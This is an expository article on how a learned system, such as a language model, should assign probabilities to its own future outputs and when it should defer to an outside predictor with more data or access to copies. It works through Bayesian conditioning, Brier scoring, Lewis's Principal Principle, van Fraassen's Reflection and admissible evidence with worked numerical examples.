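# Self-prediction by learned systems and deference to a better-informed predictor

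## What are self-prediction and deference?

Self-prediction means assigning probabilities to one's own future outputs. Deference means adopting another predictor's probability as one's own. Deference becomes relevant to self-prediction when a system has to estimate what it will do next and someone else has better information about the answer. This sometimes happens to people. For example, a man's family may know better than he does whether he will lose his temper at dinner. For a computer program that learned its behaviour from data, this is close to normal, because the people who run the program can record what it does, examine its internals and copy it.

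Philosophers developed much of the theory of deference with weather forecasters and physical chances in mind. Applying it to a program's predictions about itself requires some terms from epistemology (the theory of knowledge and belief) and machine learning.

### Credence and conditioning

Philosophers call how confident a person is in a claim a credence, and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will run late has a credence of 0.8 that it will. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), Hanti Lin sets out two norms for credences that most philosophers in the field accept.

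One norm, probabilism, requires credences to behave like probabilities: none is negative, and the credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. A well-known argument for it turns on betting. Take someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, who will pay a price in line with each credence. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so she loses $5 whatever happens. (The argument assumes that people bet as they believe, and someone who hates gambling may not.)

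The other norm concerns change. Suppose Ana wonders whether her colleague will cycle to work tomorrow, and spreads her credence over four possibilities:

| | He cycles | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Rain | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Her credence that he cycles is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. In the morning she sees rain. To condition on the rain, she drops both dry possibilities to zero and scales up the wet ones by the same factor so that they add up to 1. The wet ones added up to 0.40 before, so the factor is 2.5, and her credence that he cycles becomes 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.20.

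She could have worked out the 0.20 the night before. It is her conditional credence that he cycles given rain, written with an upright stroke for "given":

Cr(cycles | rain) = Cr(cycles and rain) / Cr(rain) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20

Conditioning means that, after learning some evidence, a person adopts the credence she already had conditional on that evidence. The evidence must include everything she learned. If she learns that it rained and that someone stole a colleague's bicycle, she must condition on both together.

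Ana can also use the table to infer the weather from his bicycle. If she has not looked outside but sees his bicycle in the rack, her credence in rain falls from 0.40 to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. Bayes' theorem is the general formula for this inference: Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E), where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence.

Someone else's forecast can be evidence too. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga describes what he calls complete deference to his local weather forecaster: given that her probability for rain is 60%, his own is also 60%. Write P for the predictor's probabilities and A for the event in question. An agent defers to the predictor about A when

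Cr(A | P(A) = x) = x

for every number x that the predictor might report. These are conditional credences, which the agent holds before any report arrives; when the report comes, conditioning does the rest. Deference in this sense is stronger than taking advice. Someone who starts at 0.7, hears 0.3 and settles on 0.5 has listened to the adviser without deferring. Nor does the "predictor" have to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers principles of the same form that treat an event's objective chance, or one's own later self, as the expert.

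### Learned systems and their outputs

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. The main examples here are language models, which continue a text piece by piece. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, are another example. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers called the system's weights. Any tendency a language model has to ask its user questions is spread over these weights, and no programmer has to write a rule for when it should ask.

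At each step of a reply, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a sampling procedure then draws one. The same prompt can therefore lead to a question one time and a direct answer another, so the model's response to that prompt can fairly be described as a probability distribution over replies.

Engineers can remove the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the sampler always take the most probable token. Replies may still vary. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed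 because the server's load varied. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. After He replaced the responsible routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The original program was deterministic in a strict sense, but its output also depended on other users' traffic, which no user could see.

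Predicting an output is a different task from producing it, even for the same program. A model produces a reply one token at a time, and this process never computes the probability that the finished reply will contain a question. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all possible replies that contain one, where each reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model that writes one reply generates only one of these possibilities. If a user asks the model for the probability, it answers a new prompt, and its answer can be wrong about what would happen under the old one.

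A test in *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) isolates the difference. The model receives a question and must name the first, second or third word it would output if it answered normally. It may not write the answer or reason step by step, and the prediction counts only if it matches the real word. In another task from the same paper, the model reads an ethical dilemma and must state the probabilities it would give after a long chain of reasoning, without producing that reasoning. It is an open question whether models know such things about themselves better than outside observers do, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results "mixed".

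### Scoring a forecast

Comparing a system's forecast of itself with an outsider's requires a measure of how good a probability was. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For an event that either happens or does not, the score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better, and one averages over many forecasts. Brier's original version added the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

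Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they thought. Squaring achieves this. If the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes q does best by announcing q. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by announcing 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale (0.21 on the scale used here). Announcing 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts varied from one occasion to the next and scored 0.19, an improvement that came from knowing something about the particular day.

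### Three ways to know more than the system does

An outside predictor can be better informed about a learned system in three quite different ways.

A better-informed predictor may have more records. A company that runs a language model can log thousands of conversations, while the model may have access to a handful or none. These records are the same kind of information that the system could have, but there are more of them. For a behaviour with a steady rate p, the typical error of an estimate from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a hundred times as many runs cut the error to a tenth. But records describe past situations, and perhaps an older version of the system.

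A better-informed predictor may be able to read the model's weights, which determine the distribution of outputs for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. A language model uses its weights to compute its outputs, but it normally cannot read them because they are not part of its input text. Even with access to the weights, it is hard to work out from billions of numbers that a model, for example, asks a question about a third of the time.

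The predictor may instead run a copy of the system on an input and observe the output, which doesn't require understanding how the system works. OpenAI researchers do this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation fixed and have the new model write the next response. They then count the bad responses to estimate how often these will occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a preview that the company has begun to use in its safety reviews.

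How much a copy of a system helps to predict it depends on what a prediction must provide. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an exact definition in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), which examines whether human beings are predictable in principle. At the start, the predictor knows only what class of thing the system belongs to. Until some time t, it receives all the system's inputs, observes what the system does, and may interact with it in permitted ways, such as asking it questions. At time t, the predictor must produce a function that takes a stream of future inputs and returns a probability distribution over the system's future behaviour. It is a "(t, ε, δ)-predictor" if, with probability at least 1 − δ over any random inputs, this distribution is within ε of the true one for the inputs that actually arrive. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences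 between the two sets of probabilities, so for a yes-or-no event with true probability 0.30, a prediction of 0.35 is off by 0.05.

Aaronson rules out giving the predictor a "magical copy" of the system at the start, which would make the task trivial. If the system is a digital computer, however, the predictor can make its own copy by reading the memory and disks without damaging anything, then emulate the machine as far ahead as it likes. When the program is deterministic, running the copy once on a given input shows what the output will be, so the right probability for anything the program might do is 0 or 1. When the program contains a random number generator, the copy will not reproduce the particular draw, but repeated runs can approximate the distribution as closely as anyone wants, which is enough to meet the definition.

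The predictor describes behaviour as a function of the inputs, but it does not forecast the inputs themselves. Aaronson notes that it is easy to construct a system that defeats every predictor by making its behaviour depend on an input stream that the predictor cannot see. A deployed language model has at least two such streams, the words that users will type and the load on the server. Suppose copies of a model add a medical disclaimer in 90% of runs when the prompt mentions a symptom and in 10% when it does not. Someone who does not know which prompt is coming, and has a credence of 0.5 that it will mention a symptom, will forecast a disclaimer with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Even with a perfect copy, that forecast is off by 0.4 for either kind of prompt. Stand-in inputs can help predict overall rates. OpenAI used public conversations from a collection called WildChat in place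 of its private ones, and reports "surprisingly accurate predictions" of real failure rates. However, a rate over many conversations is easier to predict than what a model will do in one of them.

### A running example

A user asks a language model how likely it is to produce output A, a clarifying question on a task that it will get next week. The model's memory holds ten earlier runs, and it asked a clarifying question in seven of them. With no other evidence, a natural estimate would be about 0.70. An outside predictor has run copies of the model 1,000 times. The copies asked a clarifying question in 300 of those runs, and the predictor reports a probability of about 0.30.

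The model's forecast of 0.70 is far from the predictor's 0.30. If 0.30 is the right probability, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.70 has one of 0.37. If 0.70 is right, the scores are reversed. The typical sampling error is about 0.14 for the model's ten runs and about 0.014 for the predictor's thousand. Chance alone is a poor explanation of the gap, because if each of the ten remembered runs had a 0.30 chance of containing a question, seven or more would contain one in only about 1% of such sets. The earlier tasks may have differed from the ones the copies received, or the predictor's forecast may already account for those ten runs.

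Should the model adopt 0.30 as its own credence in A? Once it has received the report, may it still use its ten runs, for example by choosing a credence slightly above 0.30?

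## Why defer to a predictor that knows everything you know?

Whether the model should adopt the outside predictor's 0.30 depends on how the predictor arrived at it. The easiest case is a predictor that starts from the model's own credences, learns something more, and conditions on it. A theorem of probability theory, with a five-line proof, shows that an agent certain it faces such a predictor should defer to it, whatever it reports.

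### A predictor that can see the task

Suppose next week's task is either easy or hard. The model's credence is 0.6 that it is easy and 0.4 that it is hard. The model also takes itself to ask a clarifying question with probability 0.1 on easy tasks and 0.6 on hard ones. Multiplying these out gives its credence in each combination:

| | Question | No question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.54 |
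| Hard | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Its credence in A, that it will ask a question, is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30. A predictor that has the same table and looks at the task reports 0.1 if the task is easy and 0.6 if it is hard, so it never reports 0.30.

The model receives only the number, but if the number is 0.6, the task must be hard. This rules out the top row, and the model's credence in a question becomes 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. If the number is 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. In both cases, the model's credence after conditioning on the report equals the number reported.

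Deferring also improves the model's expected score. If the model ignores the predictor and forecasts 0.30, its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it defers, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on an easy task and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on a hard one, for an average of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15. If it forecasts 0.20 or 0.45, the midpoint between 0.30 and the predictor's report, its expected score is 0.165. This is better than ignoring the predictor but worse than deferring.

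The improvement of 0.06 is the variance of the predictor's forecasts around the model's own credence: 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected improvement from deferring to this kind of predictor, calculated from the model's own credences, is never negative. It is zero only if the predictor is certain to report 0.30.

### The derivation

In the example, each report reveals what the predictor saw. Usually a report reveals much less, because many different findings could lead a predictor to the same number. The agent can defer without knowing which finding led to the number.

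Let Cr be the agent's credences now, after it has conditioned on everything it knows. Let B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ be the possible answers to the question of what else the predictor has learned, exactly one of which is true. If Bᵢ is the true one, the predictor's probability for A is Cr(A | Bᵢ). Now pick a number x, and collect every Bᵢ for which Cr(A | Bᵢ) = x. The predictor's probability is x exactly when one of these is true. With the sums running over this collection only:

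1. Cr(A | P(A) = x) = Cr(A and P(A) = x) / Cr(P(A) = x)
2. = Σ Cr(A and Bᵢ) / Σ Cr(Bᵢ)
3. = Σ Cr(A | Bᵢ) Cr(Bᵢ) / Σ Cr(Bᵢ)
4. = x Σ Cr(Bᵢ) / Σ Cr(Bᵢ)
5. = x

Line 1 is the definition of conditional credence, which requires that the agent give the report x positive credence. Line 2 replaces "the predictor's probability is x" with the findings that would produce it, and adds up their credences. Line 3 applies the definition from line 1 again. Line 4 holds because every Bᵢ in the collection makes the probability of A equal to x, and in line 5 the sums cancel.

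The proof relies on four assumptions. The predictor shares the agent's prior, meaning the credences from which both start. It updates by conditioning. It has forgotten nothing that the agent knows, since otherwise it would be adding Bᵢ to less evidence than Cr is based on. Finally, the agent is certain that the first three assumptions hold. Line 2 depends on that certainty because it replaces a statement about the predictor with statements about evidence inside the agent's own credences. The formula therefore fails if the agent distrusts a flawless predictor, but it holds if the agent is certain that a fraudulent one meets the first three assumptions.

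The predictor must also know which Bᵢ it has learned. Kevin Dorst's *Evidence* (2017) states the same formula for any body of evidence at least as informative as your own, though the formula can fail for a predictor that is unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones.

The predictor can still be inaccurate, because it inherits the agent's credences, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the model actually asks a question on 30% of hard tasks, rather than the 60% it expects. The predictor will still predict 0.6 on those tasks. With the other numbers unchanged, a model that defers will then do worse, averaging 0.174, than one that sticks to 0.30, which will average 0.162. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the score the agent expects, which may differ from the score it gets.

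### Chance and one's later self

The best-known principle of this form concerns objective chance, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within a year. The philosopher David Lewis stated it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) and called it the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, X the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E any evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" (roughly, evidence that bears on A only by bearing on its chance). Then

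C(A | X and E) = x

Someone who doesn't know the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person has a credence of 0.27 that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35%, and 0.51 that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. The model's 0.30 came from the same kind of average, taken over the predictor's possible outputs.

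Chance is not anybody's opinion, but it behaves like the opinion of a very well-informed predictor. Lewis shows that, if his principle is right, the chance of A equals the credence that any reasonable initial credence function gives to A conditional on the complete history of the world so far and the complete truth about how chances depend on history. He pictures the possibilities as a surface divided into tiny squares, one for each combination of a history and a theory of chance. Within a square, the possibilities where A is true are black and the others white. Blur the picture and each square turns a uniform grey, darker where A is more probable. To say that A has a chance of x is to say that the actual world lies somewhere in the region of one particular shade. The squares are the Bᵢ of the derivation, and the shade is x. (Lewis adds that with infinitely many squares the step from the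 squares to the region can fail, in cases he calls peculiar.)

Still, the Principal Principle and the theorem have different justifications. The theorem depends on the stipulation that the predictor started from the agent's credences, and Lewis makes no such stipulation about chance. He asks the reader questions about coins and offers the answers, which he hopes are obvious, as evidence for the principle.

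In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about a person's own later self, which he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is the person's credence now and Cr₁ her credence at some later time. If she is sure that tomorrow she will be 80% confident that her team will win, she should be 80% confident today.

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection with bets placed at different times. Suppose the fan has a credence of 0.5 that her credence in a win will be 0.8 tomorrow, but her current credence in a win, conditional on that, is only 0.6. Today she sells a bookmaker a ticket for $60 that is worth $100 if the team wins, and they agree to cancel the sale if her credence tomorrow isn't 0.8. She also makes an even bet with him, in which she wins $10 if her credence tomorrow is 0.8 and loses $10 if it isn't. If it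 is 0.8, she buys the ticket back for $80, so she loses $20 on the ticket and wins $10 on the side bet. If it isn't, the sale is canceled and she loses the side bet. She loses $10 in both cases, even though she considered each bet fair when she accepted it.

Haim Gaifman introduced the general term "expert" in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, which first appeared in 1986. A probability function is an expert for an agent about A if the agent defers to it about A. Whether it is an expert in this sense depends on the agent's credences, so a forecaster can be an expert for one listener but not for another who distrusts her. An expert about rain also need not be one about the stock market.

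### More data, or better judgment

In the derivation, the predictor's only advantage is information. It draws the same conclusions from any given evidence as the agent would. People often defer instead to someone who is better at judging evidence, and Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) distinguishes this kind of expert from one who has more evidence. Suppose a junior engineer and a statistician both have the records of the model's ten earlier runs. The engineer counts seven questions and says 0.70. The statistician notices that all seven came on hard tasks, expects mostly easy ones next week, and says 0.40. Since she has no evidence that he lacks, there is no extra finding he could update on to reach her credences, and the derivation gives him no reason to defer to her. He needs some other reason, such as her record on earlier forecasts.

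*Reflection and Disagreement* applies a similar distinction to Elga's weather forecaster. When Elga defers to her completely, he relies on both her information and the way she forms opinions from it. Either can fail without the other. She may have all the data but be drunk, or be sober but not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain.

Her ignorance of the seeding does not make her forecast useless. Elga's proposal is to believe what she would believe if someone told her about it. He calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru. If X is the extra information that the agent has and the adviser lacks, then

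Cr(A | the adviser's probabilities are P) = P(A | X)

Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.05. She gives 0.01 to someone having seeded the clouds, and 0.006 to seeding followed by rain. Her probability for rain conditional on seeding is 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.6, and Elga should adopt 0.6. If the two share a prior, this is what someone with both sets of evidence would believe, because conditioning on her evidence and then on his gives the same result as conditioning on both together. But the forecaster has to tell Elga more than her 5% for rain, because he cannot compute the 0.6 from that alone.

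The same formula applies to the running example if the predictor's evidence does not include the model's ten remembered runs. If the predictor would weigh each of those runs the same as each of its own thousand, adding them would bring its total to 307 questions in 1,010 runs and raise its estimate from 0.300 to about 0.304. The model should adopt that estimate. If the predictor's evidence already includes the ten runs, the model has no information to add, and the formula reduces to ordinary deference.

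Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. He will become confident of snow tomorrow if he hears that his forecaster is, but if he hears that she is confident it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain that they can recognise one.

### When the later self knows less

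Critics of Reflection looked for cases where a person could reasonably reject their own future opinions. Briggs collects six types, most of which violate one of the assumptions behind the derivation.

David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is certain that she will take LSQ tonight knows what her credence will be, so according to Reflection she should already be 99% confident that she can fly. But the drug is no evidence that she can fly, and the credence it produces does not come from conditioning on true evidence.

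William Talbott gives a case that involves no drug. Someone is eating spaghetti for dinner. Much later he will have forgotten the meal and remember only that he used to have spaghetti about 10% of the time. Reflection would require him, even while looking at his plate, to assign a credence of 0.10 to there being spaghetti on it. His later self may reason perfectly well but has less evidence.

A person can lose information even if her memory works. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will reach Shangri-La. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and on arrival the monks replace her memories with memories of the mountains. If she takes the mountain path, she is certain of this while she travels. When she arrives, her memories are genuine and intact, but she would have the same memories if she had come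 by sea, so her credence that she came by the mountains falls to 1/2. The derivation requires that the later self's evidence still support everything the earlier evidence supported, and an intact memory does not guarantee this.

Elga retells another of Arntzenius's cases using a train. A passenger without a watch is 50% confident that her train will ever come, and she is sure that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she won't know whether the hour is up, so her confidence will have slipped to, say, 40%. She can foresee this drop at the start, but it gives her no reason to begin at 40%. She should instead match the credence she would have after 55 minutes if she also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

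In a different kind of alleged counterexample, a scientist at a small university believes that she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens devised an earlier version of the case and counted it against Reflection, because expecting contrary evidence seems different from having it. Briggs accepts Reflection's implication that the scientist should lower her credence now if she expects true and representative evidence and expects to respond to it correctly. This fits the derivation, in which an agent's present credence is the average of the credences that the coming evidence might warrant, so a scientist who is sure that the evidence will warrant a low credence already has grounds for one.

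Van Fraassen (1995) answered that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. He also offered a new argument for Reflection that does not use bets. The old betting argument does prove too much, since a bookmaker can trade with someone before and after an expected dose of LSQ and take her money. Christensen concluded that such schemes reveal no fault, because a person's beliefs at two times need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since nobody could plan or reason over time without some consistency between earlier and later beliefs. On Briggs's account, the bookmaker's profit can reveal "self-doubt" rather than incoherence, because the person expects, perhaps rightly, that her later self will bet badly.

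### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs's Qualified Reflection repairs Reflection by keeping van Fraassen's formula but applying it only when a person is certain that she will condition on whatever she learns and that what she learns will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own credences, that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will be hers, and that she can be sure conditioning is the right way to update. Under these conditions, the principle follows from the probability axioms by the five-line derivation, with the later self as the predictor.

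Few people are certain that they will always update correctly, and Qualified Reflection has no advice for someone with even a slight doubt. So Briggs adds a version with a correction term, Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is how much the person expects a later credence of r to exceed the credence her evidence will then warrant. To compute it, she takes each body of evidence she might have when her credence is r, subtracts from r the credence that evidence would warrant, and averages the differences, weighting each by how likely that evidence is given that her credence is r.

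Patrick Maher's example of a persuasive magician shows how the correction works. A woman is 90% confident that her friend Persi knows how a fair coin landed. She also knows he is so eloquent that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so his word warrants a credence of 0.95. Her later credence will be 1, which is 0.05 too high, so her credence in heads now, supposing she will become certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In the LSQ case, if no evidence she might get could warrant a credence of 0.99 and the drugged opinion has no bearing on whether she can fly, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves her credence where it was.

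Distorted Reflection is true of every coherent agent because its correction, written out in full, is r minus the credence that the person wants to find. Briggs acknowledges this and compares the formula to Bayes' theorem, which also follows from the probability axioms and is useful because it breaks a hard quantity into easier ones. Distorted Reflection is little help to someone unless she has some idea of how her later self will go wrong.

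The correction can also be zero when the assumptions fail. A person may think her later self will misjudge the evidence but is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. If the errors cancel out for a given r, she should adopt r, though Briggs calls this a "lucky coincidence". The correction can also differ between reports. In Briggs's example, a later credence of 0.45 in a scientific hypothesis that is hard to test may well come from sound reasoning, while a later credence of 1 is more likely to come from overconfidence. The same arithmetic applies to an outside predictor. If the model estimates that reports of 0.30 are 0.05 too high on average, it should adopt 0.25 when it receives one, even if it would adopt 0.10 after a report of 0.10.

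## Which evidence can an agent use while it defers?

A model that adopts the predictor's estimate of 0.30 still has the record of its own ten runs, seven of which contained a question. Adjusting for those runs uses the same information twice if the predictor has already counted them, but ignoring them wastes information if the predictor has never seen them. Lewis addressed the same problem for chance by adding a proviso to the Principal Principle, which says that a person's credence in an event should equal its known chance unless she has what he called inadmissible evidence.

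### Lewis's proviso

Lewis introduces the distinction with a coin toss at noon. Someone is sure that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She also knows that its centre of mass is off, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. As long as she stays sure of the 50% chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%. The records bear on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, and she has no doubt about the chance. (She may be unreasonably stubborn, but one can still ask what a stubborn person should believe about the coin.)

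In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. She is just as sure as before that the chance just before noon was 50%, but her credence in heads should now be close to 100%. Lewis gives the same answer if the witness tells her only that the noon toss was one of ten tosses, nine of which landed heads.

The old records are admissible, but the witness's testimony is not. According to Lewis, admissible evidence changes what a person should expect to happen "entirely by way of credence about the chances". He wrote that he had "no definition of admissibility to offer", but he named two kinds of information that are generally admissible. One is history up to the time in question, including every earlier toss and every detail of the coin and the tosser. The other is information about how chances depend on history, for example that a coin with a certain structure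 would have a certain chance of heads.

Both kinds have exceptions. Suppose a woman enters a labyrinth at 11:00, chooses her turns by tossing a coin, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. At 11:00, the fact that her chance will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is inadmissible because it reveals that she will have bad luck in the first half hour. The fact that her chance would be 26% if she were at a certain spot at 11:30 is admissible because it leaves open whether she will be there. Statements about the past can also reveal the future. Anyone who knows at noon that Fred was "mortally wounded at 11:58" knows that Fred will die of the wound.

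Lewis said only that history is admissible "as a rule", because the past might contain seers who foresee how chance processes will turn out, or time travellers who have seen the outcomes. Later writers often use a crystal ball as the example. Lewis set such cases aside and carried on as if all history were admissible.

The principle depends heavily on which evidence counts as admissible. It would never apply if no evidence were admissible, and it would contradict itself if all evidence were, because someone who saw a fair coin land heads would need a credence of both 1 and 0.5 in heads. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that philosophers do not agree on what should count as admissible, which leaves the principle's content unsettled. *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* uses a working test from Michael Thau (1994), who counts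 a proposition as inadmissible if it provides direct information about the outcome of some chance event.

Thau's test works better for chance than for an outside predictor. The model's memory of ten old runs provides no direct information about next week's output, but the predictor may lack data from those runs.

### Screening off

Lewis's phrase "entirely by way of" can be turned into a formula that covers any predictor. Evidence E is admissible for an event A when

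Cr(A | P(A) = x and E) = x

for every report x that is compatible with E. In the vocabulary of statistics, the report screens off E from A: once the agent knows the report, E makes no further difference.

E may change the agent's credence substantially before the report arrives. In the earlier example, the model asks questions on 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and the predictor can see the task. If the model learns only that the task is hard, its credence that it will ask a question rises from 0.30 to 0.60. If it has already received a report of 0.60, its credence stays at 0.60 when it learns that the task is hard.

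Whether evidence is admissible depends on the event being predicted as well as on the predictor. Briggs, following Thau, points out that rain in London tomorrow may be admissible evidence about a lottery draw but cannot be admissible evidence about whether it will rain there tomorrow.

Any E that the predictor already has is admissible, and the proof is a small change to the five-line derivation. Start with the agent's credences before it takes E into account, and suppose it is certain that the predictor shares them, updates by conditioning, and knows whether E is true. Let B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ again be the possible answers to what the predictor has learned. Because the predictor knows whether E is true, each Bᵢ either implies E or rules it out. Collect every Bᵢ that implies E and for which Cr(A | Bᵢ) = x. The statement "P(A) = x and E" is true exactly when one of these is true, so, with the sums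 running over this collection,

Cr(A | P(A) = x and E) = Σ Cr(A | Bᵢ) Cr(Bᵢ) / Σ Cr(Bᵢ) = x

Without E, the collection would have been larger, but every member would still have made the probability of A equal to x. Removing some members therefore doesn't change the average.

In Lewis's picture of tiny grey squares, such an E keeps or discards whole squares. Each square is black where A is true and white where A is false. Evidence that the predictor lacks may divide a square and keep a larger share of the black than of the white. This changes the probability of A, and the predictor's report cannot reflect that change.

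Evidence that the predictor lacks can still be admissible if it is irrelevant to the question. For example, the model might have information about which typeface its user prefers. If this information would not change the predictor's probability for a question, the model can defer on that question without discarding the information.

### The ten remembered runs

To apply the definition to the running example, one has to say what the model and the predictor believed before any runs. Suppose both treated every possible rate of questions, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and both treat all the runs, including next week's, as independent draws at the same unknown rate p. After k questions in n runs, the probability of a question on the next run is

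∫ pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp / ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it pulls small samples towards one half. On its own memory alone, the model's credence would be 8/12, or 0.667, which is slightly below the 0.70 it would get by simple counting.

If the predictor's 1,000 runs include the model's ten, the 300 questions in those runs give a probability of 301/1,002, or 0.300. The ten runs are admissible, but the model should stay at 0.300 because even a slight upward adjustment would count them twice.

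If the predictor has not seen the ten runs, adding them raises the probability to 308/1,012, or 0.304, the same as simple counting gave. The ten runs are then inadmissible, strictly speaking, but a model that ignored them would be off by only 0.004. A model that does not know whether the predictor counted them should average the two answers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each case after receiving the report. The result lies between 0.300 and 0.304.

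The model's own ten runs matter much more if the predictor has little data. If the predictor had run only ten copies and seen three questions, it would report 4/12, or 0.333. The pooled record would be ten questions in twenty runs, which gives 11/22, or 0.50. A model that deferred to the 0.333 would give its own runs no weight, although they are as informative as the predictor's.

The report alone does not reveal which situation the model is in. These three predictors would all report exactly one third, and none of them has seen the model's runs:

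| Predictor's own runs | Report | After adding the model's ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 questions in 1 run | 0.333 | 0.615 |
| 3 questions in 10 runs | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 333 questions in 1,000 runs | 0.333 | 0.337 |

The model needs to know how much evidence lies behind the number, as well as whether that evidence overlaps with its own.

A log of the output is a more extreme case. Suppose a model has relied on a week-old forecast that gave a 0.30 chance of its output containing a question, and someone leaks the log to it after the task is over. If the log is accurate and shows a question, the model's credence should be 1. No forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can screen off an accurate log. Even a log that is wrong 5% of the time is inadmissible, because a recorded question raises the credence from 0.30 to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 0.89. A system that reads its own words as it writes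 has a partial log of this kind.

### Forecasts of a rate and forecasts of a count

Whether a record of earlier runs is admissible depends on the kind of forecast. Suppose a predictor tells the model, before ten new runs begin, that exactly three will contain a question, but not which three. The model's credence should be 0.3 for each run. If two of the first four runs then contain a question, only one of the remaining six will, so the model's credence for the fifth run should fall to 1/6.

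Now suppose the predictor instead reports that each run independently has a 0.3 probability of containing a question. The model again starts with a credence of 0.3 for each run. If two of the first four runs contain a question, its credence for the fifth stays at 0.3, because the runs are independent and earlier results carry no information about later ones once the probability is known.

The forecast may also be an estimate from earlier runs. If the predictor's number came from three questions in ten runs with a uniform prior, two questions in four further runs raise it from 0.333 to 6/16, or 0.375. The same four results can therefore lower the model's credence, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what the predictor's number represents.

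The forecast of exactly three questions resembles the report of Lewis's witness that nine of ten tosses landed heads. The forecast contains information about how the runs will turn out, so each result is evidence about the runs still to come. Lewis insists on distinguishing chance from frequency for a related reason. Ten tosses with equal chances of heads can produce any number of heads from zero to ten, so knowing the chance does not determine how many land heads.

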